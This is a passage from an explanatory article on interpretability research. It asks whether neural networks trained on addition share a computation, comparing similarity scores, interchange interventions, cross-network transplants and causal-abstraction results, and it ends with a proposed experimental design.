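The activations left at the neurons after the output directions are removed can help identify the method. In a Pizza network, where each neuron has equal phases for a and b, these activations are the same for 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. If the phases are independent, as they nearly are in the concatenating design, the two orders leave different activations. For one circle of the same frequency, the CKA between the remaining activations in the two kinds of network would still be about 0.7, because both contain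 waves in a and b. A high score after removal may therefore show only that the networks represent their inputs similarly.

### Changing the outputs

Removing directions from a trained network shows what its output layer uses. But during training, the output directions also influence which circles form in earlier layers, and removing directions afterward doesn't undo that influence. To measure it, researchers have to train networks with different outputs.

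Renaming the answers is not enough to test the effect of the output directions. Suppose one network learns a + b and another learns the same sums with the answers in a scrambled order, so that 8 might become 51. Each answer has its own learned output direction, and the random initial directions don't place 8 next to 7 or 9. The second network therefore has the same task as the first, with its output directions listed in another order. If the two networks match as well as before, the output directions could still be the reason they match.

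The test becomes informative if researchers fix the output directions before training. They could give two networks the directions from Nanda and colleagues' finished network and use separate seeds for everything else. Training would then favor circles of frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in both networks. If fixing the directions raises the average CKA from the 0.09 expected for independent frequencies to nearly 1, shared output directions are enough to make the final states match, even between networks that combine a and b differently.

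In a second pair of networks, one would receive the original directions and the other those of the doubled copy. If their final states follow the fixed directions, their CKA should be close to 0, even if both use the same method. Their embeddings would probably differ too, because simple neurons need waves in a and b at the same frequencies as the logits they produce. In that case, the output directions could also account for the similarity or difference between two networks' embeddings, although the output layer never receives the embeddings directly.

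## Which experiments can show that the computation is shared?

Two networks trained on addition can have similar hidden states because they share data, initial weights or output directions. To find out whether they also compute the sum in the same way, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether both networks respond alike.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention replaces part of the hidden state in one run (the base run) with the corresponding part from a run on another problem (the donor run). Suppose a Clock with p = 12 computes 8 + 6 = 2 in the base run and 3 + 5 = 8 in the donor run. At the layer that holds the sum, the base state is (0.5, 0.87) and the donor state is (−0.5, −0.87). If we copy the donor's coordinates into the base run and the answer changes from 2 to 8, later layers must be using those coordinates.

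In a trained network, we usually don't know in advance which directions hold the sum. Juan and colleagues found such directions in Gemma with distributed alignment search (DAS). This method leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts a table R, whose columns are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. If b is the base state and d the donor state, the new state is

b + R(Rᵀd − Rᵀb).

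Rᵀb and Rᵀd are the coordinates of the base and donor states along the chosen directions. The formula replaces the base state's coordinates with the donor's and keeps the rest of the base state. DAS adjusts R to maximize the probability of the donor's answer. Researchers then test R on new problems and compare its directions with an equal number of random ones.

A swap can leave the answer unchanged even though the network uses the swapped part. In an adder with five equally strong circles, replacing one circle leaves four that still favour the base answer. Researchers therefore need to swap both single directions and groups of them, and to record the logits as well as the answer.

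### Moving a state from one network to another

A transplant applies the same idea to two networks. Network B works on the base problem, and network A supplies the change. The researcher first finds the directions R_A and R_B that hold the sum in each network. Next, the researcher fits a rotation Q and a scale α that turn changes in A's coordinates into the corresponding changes in B's. If A's states for the base and donor problems are b_A and d_A, and B's state for the base problem is b_B, the new state in B is

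b_B + αR_B Q R_Aᵀ(d_A − b_A).

Suppose networks A and B both place the numbers on a clock face, but B's circle is 1.5 times as large and turned by 90 degrees. Changing the sum from 2 to 8 changes A's state by (−1, −1.73). Rotating and scaling that change to match B's circle gives (2.60, −1.50). Adding this to B's state for 2, (−1.30, 0.75), gives (1.30, −0.75), which is where B places 8.

The researcher has to test the map on sums not used to fit it. With p = 113, the researcher could fit the map on 80 sums and count how often B gives the donor's answer on the other 33. An unrestricted linear map between states with 128 entries could match those 80 sums perfectly even if the states were random.

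Two controls test whether the map itself matters. A random rotation tests whether any change of the same size would work. A map fitted after shuffling A's labels shows how much the fitting procedure can achieve by itself. When Juan and colleagues transplanted changes between text and images in Gemma, random rotations recovered no more than about 1% of the effect. They used the shuffled-label control only for identifying unseen numbers, where its accuracy was 5.2%, compared with 5% for guessing.

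Their transplants needed the top 16 to 19 of the 22 directions, ranked by how strongly they matched between text and images, to produce 95% of the causal effect, although fewer directions gave a close geometric match. A similarity score dominated by the strongest directions could therefore miss some that the answer depends on.

These transplants were all within one network. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tried transplants between separately trained language models, using questions rather than arithmetic. A small neural network learned to map one model's middle-layer states to another's. For three pairs of models, when given a new question, the mapped state was closest to the correct state among 20 candidates in 45 to 50% of cases.

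Inserting the mapped states while the second model generated text had a detectable effect in only one of these pairs. In that pair, the text matched the donor's question in 23.3% of 30 trials, compared with 0% when the state came from a wrong question. The two pairs in which Mistral-7B received the states showed no effect. There were few trials, and another way of inserting the states might have worked better, but the study shows that a good match between hidden states does not guarantee that transplanting them will work.

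In modular addition, a transplant can also fail between networks that share an algorithm. If we insert the state for 8 from Nanda and colleagues' network into its doubled copy, the copy outputs 4, because that state represents 4 in the copy. Researchers should therefore try every relabelling on the fitting sums and test the best one on the held-out sums. If no single relabelling matches all the frequencies, they can transplant one circle at a time and check whether the logits change as predicted.

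### Testing the steps before the sum

A successful transplant at the layer that holds the sum shows that B's later layers can use A's result. The two networks may still have computed that result differently. For example, the lookup table that stores points on a circle would also pass this test.

Researchers can run the same test on the operands by replacing B's state for the first number with A's state for 3. B should then add 3 to the second number. This table would fail the test, because it encodes the operands as lists in which every number is equally far from every other, and no rotation turns a circle into such lists. But another table could accept operands on a circle, convert them to lists, and look up the answer. Matching the states for the operands and the answer therefore does not test the steps between them.

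For a network with one circle, a simple test of these steps is to reverse the sign of everything the neurons receive. On the clock face, a Pizza's midpoint for 8 + 6 is at 210 degrees. Reversing the sign moves it to 30 degrees, and doubling the angle gives 60, so the answer is still 2. A Clock has already placed the sum at 60 degrees by this point, so reversing the sign moves it to 240 degrees and changes the answer to 8. In the lookup table, no neuron would respond, and all the answers would tie.

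These predictions come from the ideal formulas, and the test does not distinguish between all the methods. The concatenating design would respond like the Pizza, because its neurons also receive separate waves in a and b. In transformers with ordinary attention, some neurons also receive waves in a + b. Reversing each kind of wave separately would show how much each contributes to the answer.

### Quantities that a network holds but does not pass on

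A step-by-step formula for a task suggests which intermediate quantities to look for, but finding them isn't enough. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show this with a task related to addition only through place value. Their networks receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and output the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For example, 100 is 6 × 16 + 4, so in base 16 the digit at position 1 is 6 and the digit at position 0 is 4. The formula is

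⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Three ten-layer transformers trained from different seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases they had not seen. Linear decoders predicted the formula's intermediate quantities from the hidden states at the token for D, with an R² of 1.00 for B^D and 0.96 for N/B^D. A linear function of N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so the networks had made these quantities much easier to decode linearly.

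Decoders could read much of this information from untrained networks with the same seeds, in some cases nearly as well as after training. A high R² could therefore come partly from the architecture and the input encoding rather than from training.

To find out what the networks use, Darade and Thorat changed only what the answer positions read from the token for D. They took replacements from donor problems that differed in one input:

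| Input that differs in the donor | Network keeps its own answer | Network gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number N | 100% | 0% |
| Base B | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position D | 0% | 99.84% |

Using a donor with a different number or base did not change the answer, as it should have if this route carried N/B^D. For example, when N = 100, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 6. With N = 200 in the donor, the quotient rises from 6.25 to 12.5, but the network still outputs 6. With D = 0 in the donor, it outputs 4. The route therefore supplies the answer positions with information about which digit to report, not with the quotient, even though a decoder can find the quotient there.

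The layers where this route affects accuracy also don't match the layers where decoders read the quotient well. Blocking the route in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 0 and 1 alone lowered accuracy to 73%. Decoders read the quotient most easily at layer 2, and they still read it well in later layers that contributed little through this route.

The result concerns one route, and the networks may still compute the quotient where they assemble the answer. Darade and Thorat did not work out that final calculation, so the networks could combine N, B and D differently there. They did find good evidence that the three networks send information along similar routes. A search found 18 connections between token positions that mattered in at least one network, and 17 of them mattered in all three. When each network kept only the connections found in it, average accuracy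 was 93.4%.

### The same kind of circle with a different role

Language models that represent numbers on circles can also differ in how much their answers depend on those circles. Juan and colleagues compared Gemma4-12B-it with Llama3.1-8B, a text model from Meta. They ordered the directions that control each model's answer by how closely they matched the circular patterns in its hidden states, then swapped only some of them:

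| Directions swapped | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma4-12B-it |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 closest to the circles | about 84% of the full effect | about 23% |
| The rest (5 in Llama, 11 in Gemma) | little effect | about 7% |

In Gemma, only swapping both groups together produced the full effect. Moving hidden states directly along the circles to change the answer made the intended number the top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama, but only about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance.

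Plots of Gemma's hidden states nonetheless show the last digits in order around a circle from about layer 35. The circles alone are therefore a poor guide to what controls Gemma's answer, and seeing them in both models isn't enough to predict that the same changes will work in both. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, while Gemma writes one digit at a time. This may explain part of the difference between the models, so the comparison doesn't show that they add differently.

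### One set of sub-tasks in 27 adders

Quirke and colleagues found the same set of sub-tasks in all 27 of their models that add accurately, 14 of which also subtract. This is the strongest evidence that networks trained on addition share a computation.

They tested whether these sub-tasks are enough to produce the answers in a five-digit adder. They kept the 48 of its 152 parts that the search had identified and replaced the outputs of the others with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy. When they kept 48 random parts instead, the network lost all its accuracy. A harsher version replaced the other parts' outputs with values from different problems, and the network retained 62% of its accuracy.

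Quirke and colleagues compared how networks respond to the same intermediate quantity by gradually moving the carry signal from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value. The answer digit jumped at a threshold instead of passing through intermediate values, as it should if the network treats the signal as a yes-or-no carry. They found this response in adders for 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits and in two networks that also subtract. This comes much closer to evidence of a shared computation than a similarity score does, because it shows how changing one quantity affects the next step.

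The networks could share sub-tasks without having matching hidden states. They differed in the arrangement of the clusters, the choice of attention heads, and the timing. The final carry became readable two tokens late in networks for five or six digits, and three tokens late in a network for eight digits. A researcher who compared the same head and token in two networks could easily get a low similarity score despite the shared sub-tasks.

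Testing one part at a time can also miss a shared step. In a six-digit network that adds and subtracts, the parts identified by the search retained only about half the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers. Restoring about ten more parts, mainly attention heads, raised this to at least 94%. Replacing the outputs of the heads that carried the borrow together changed the affected digit every time, while replacing any single head's output had almost no effect.

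The 27 networks are not independent cases, though. According to Quirke and colleagues' tables, ten of them began training with weights copied from an addition network. The other 17 used only three seeds among them, although they differed in size, number of digits or length of training. It is unclear how many of their initial weights any of these 17 share.

Requiring near-perfect accuracy also limits which methods can appear. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed an earlier one-layer network that was right about 99% of the time but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. For example, it answered 0901 instead of 1001 for 555 + 446. An accurate network has to resolve such carries, so the search was bound to find some way of resolving them. The step response and the interchange interventions are stronger evidence because they show how the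 networks resolve them.

### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Quirke and colleagues had to describe an algorithm before they could search for it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare two networks without first describing their algorithms. In the paper, an interpretation is a description of how a network solves a task, and an implementation is a network that fits that description. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

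Their procedure approximates this by making variants of each network. It changes only parts that don't contribute to the task, so the variants should keep the same interpretation. It then measures whether each network's hidden states are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, up to a linear map. If q is the share of trials in which its own variant is closer, the score is

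congruity = 1 − |2q − 1|.

If the networks have equivalent interpretations, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. The score falls to 0.8 if the network's own variant is closer 60% of the time, and to 0 if it is always closer.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four programs that sort the list and two that count, converted each into a transformer, and made 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

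They then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. These results support the method, but none of the experiments in the main text involves addition.

The same paper proves an upper and a lower bound that connect similar hidden states to similar interpretations:

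d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

d_interp ≥ (d_repr − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ)/(L + 1)

The distance between the interpretations, d_interp, measures how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. The distance between the hidden states, d_repr, is the error that remains after fitting linear maps between them. The other terms are:

- κ₁ and κ₂: the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation
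- δ₁ and δ₂: the error in predicting each network's outputs linearly from its hidden states, and the reverse
- Δ: the difference between the two networks' outputs
- ω: the error in using hidden states to measure distances between circuits
- L: how strongly a small change in a circuit can affect the hidden states

According to the upper bound, similar hidden states imply similar interpretations only if each interpretation allows little variation. The interpretation "add angles on circles" allows a lot of variation because the circles can have any frequencies, so κ is large and the bound guarantees little even if d_repr is 0.

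The lower bound is also weak for many adders. The doubled copy and the original assign very different logits to wrong answers, so Δ is large. In early layers, where a network has only separate waves in a and b, no linear map can produce the logits of a modular sum from them, so δ is large too.

Congruity would be 0 for the original network and its doubled copy, even though both use the same operations. Changing unused parts of a network doesn't change its frequencies, so the original would always be closer to its own variants than to the doubled copy. To avoid this for modular addition, researchers would have to include relabelled networks among the variants or allow relabelling when they compare hidden states.

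### Can a flexible map fit any algorithm?

Interchange interventions depend on a map between hidden states and the quantities in an algorithm. DAS uses a rotation, but the general theory, causal abstraction, also allows nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network can match any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that every possible output can be produced by some hidden state.

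An intervention can succeed because the map used to read and change the hidden states does the arithmetic itself. For example, we could test whether a network for addition modulo 113 uses the carries of the school method, which it doesn't need because it receives each number as a single token. If every pair of numbers has its own hidden state, a nonlinear map can identify the pair, work out the carry, and write it in a separate coordinate. After we swap that coordinate, the reverse map can choose a hidden state that produces the answer the school method requires.

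Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised language models on the task of identifying who receives something. The maps also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot solve that task. In small untrained networks on another task, they reached over 80%. Interchange accuracy with nonlinear maps like these is therefore no evidence that a network uses the proposed algorithm.

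Transplants would have the same problem. A nonlinear map could decode the sum from A's circles and encode it on B's, whatever their frequencies. Testing on held-out sums would detect a map that had memorised the sums it was fitted on, but not one that had learned to convert between the circles.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that if a linear decoder can read some information, later parts of the system can plausibly use it easily too. It reports no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, but it cites small recurrent networks with clearly nonlinear representations. Linear maps would miss such cases, so a failed linear test cannot rule out an algorithm.

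Linear maps can also give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that has no effect on the output. Suppose this neuron is 1 when a column carries and 0 otherwise, the answer depends on a different "causal" direction, and the base and donor states differ only in the neuron, by 1. If the map uses a direction halfway between the neuron and the causal direction, the swap changes the state by 0.5 along each. The answer may then change even though the base and donor states had the same value along the causal direction. Researchers can detect this by swapping the neuron and the causal direction separately.

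*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even when a network and an algorithm agree under all matching interventions, their agreement alone does not show where the network represents each quantity. Locating the quantities requires a further condition that assigns each one a separate part of the network.

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers can still test the same kind of map on an untrained network and on a rival algorithm. If it succeeds on those too, its success on the trained network is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect match as training progressed, so comparing maps of equal complexity may still show what training has changed. For two adders with five circles each, a rotation from the ten relevant dimensions of one to those of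 the other has only 45 adjustable numbers, so it is much less able to create a match by itself.

### A combined design

One experiment on addition modulo 113 could distinguish between most of the explanations for similar geometry. Researchers would train four groups of network pairs, one for each combination of same or different initial weights and same or disjoint training sums. Each network would train on 30% of the sums, and another 40% would serve as a test set for all four groups. Each network would see its training sums in a different order.

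To test whether two networks share a computation, researchers would first measure the similarity of their neurons' outputs, both with and without the directions that the output layer reads. They would compare the results with those from untrained pairs, from relabelled networks, and from removing the same number of random directions. They would then transplant the representations of operands and sums between the networks, and compare how both networks respond to changes in the steps between operands and sum, such as the sign reversal.

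| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Similarity is higher with the same initial weights, whichever sums the networks trained on | Shared initial weights |
| Similarity is higher with the same training sums, whichever weights the networks started from | Shared training examples |
| Similarity is high in all four groups, and in untrained networks or networks trained on random answers | Regular inputs or a shared architecture |
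| Similarity is high in all four groups but falls to the baseline without the directions that the output reads, and changes to the intermediate steps have different effects | Shared output directions |
| Changes to the intermediate steps have the same effects in both networks, on held-out sums and after relabelling if necessary | A shared computation at the tested level of detail, whether or not the similarity score is high |

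Researchers would need many pairs of networks because frequencies vary so much between networks. If each network learns five random frequencies, the CKA of a single pair has a standard deviation of about 0.12. Suppose that sharing the initial weights raises the average CKA from 0.09 to 0.18, with the same standard deviation. The difference would be about 1.6 standard errors with ten pairs per group and about 3.6 with fifty.

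Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, two networks may learn the same method because they started with the same weights. Changing the intermediate steps would then have matching effects in the two groups with shared initial weights but not in the others. Networks in those two groups would share a computation, but networks with different initial weights might not.
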